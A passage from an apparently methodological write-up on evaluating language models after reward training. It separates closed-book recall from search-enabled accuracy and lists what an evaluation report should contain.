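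A model's score with a search engine depends on how well it uses search as well as on what it recalls. A model might lose 4 points of closed-book accuracy and lose nothing with search, because it can look up the missing facts. This loss of recall would matter little to someone who always uses the model with search. Training that made a model overconfident could also lower its score with search while leaving its recall intact, because the model would look things up less often. Jackson and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated models may ignore tools when they need them. They also argue that stored knowledge helps a model to search, for example by letting it recognise an acronym.

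The two conditions therefore need separate scores. When search is available, it is also worth recording whether the model searched, found a page with the answer, and used that page correctly. Without those records, evaluators can't tell whether a fall in the score came from the search engine or from the model's decision not to use it.

### What a report should contain

- The starting and trained models, the grader that supplied the reward, and the kinds of question it covered.
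- The number of questions in each popularity band and each kind, with the measure of popularity.
- Counts of right, wrong and unattempted answers before and after training, with a table of how answers changed.
- The paired changes for rare and common entities, the difference between them, and their standard errors.
- Forced-answer accuracy for both versions of the model.
- Results from every training run, including collapsed ones, and from a null test on the starting model.
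- The number of comparisons, which of them the developers planned in advance, and the correction they used.
- The prompts, temperature, number of samples per question, and whether the model could search.
- The test grader's version and its measured error rates for each band, before and after training.
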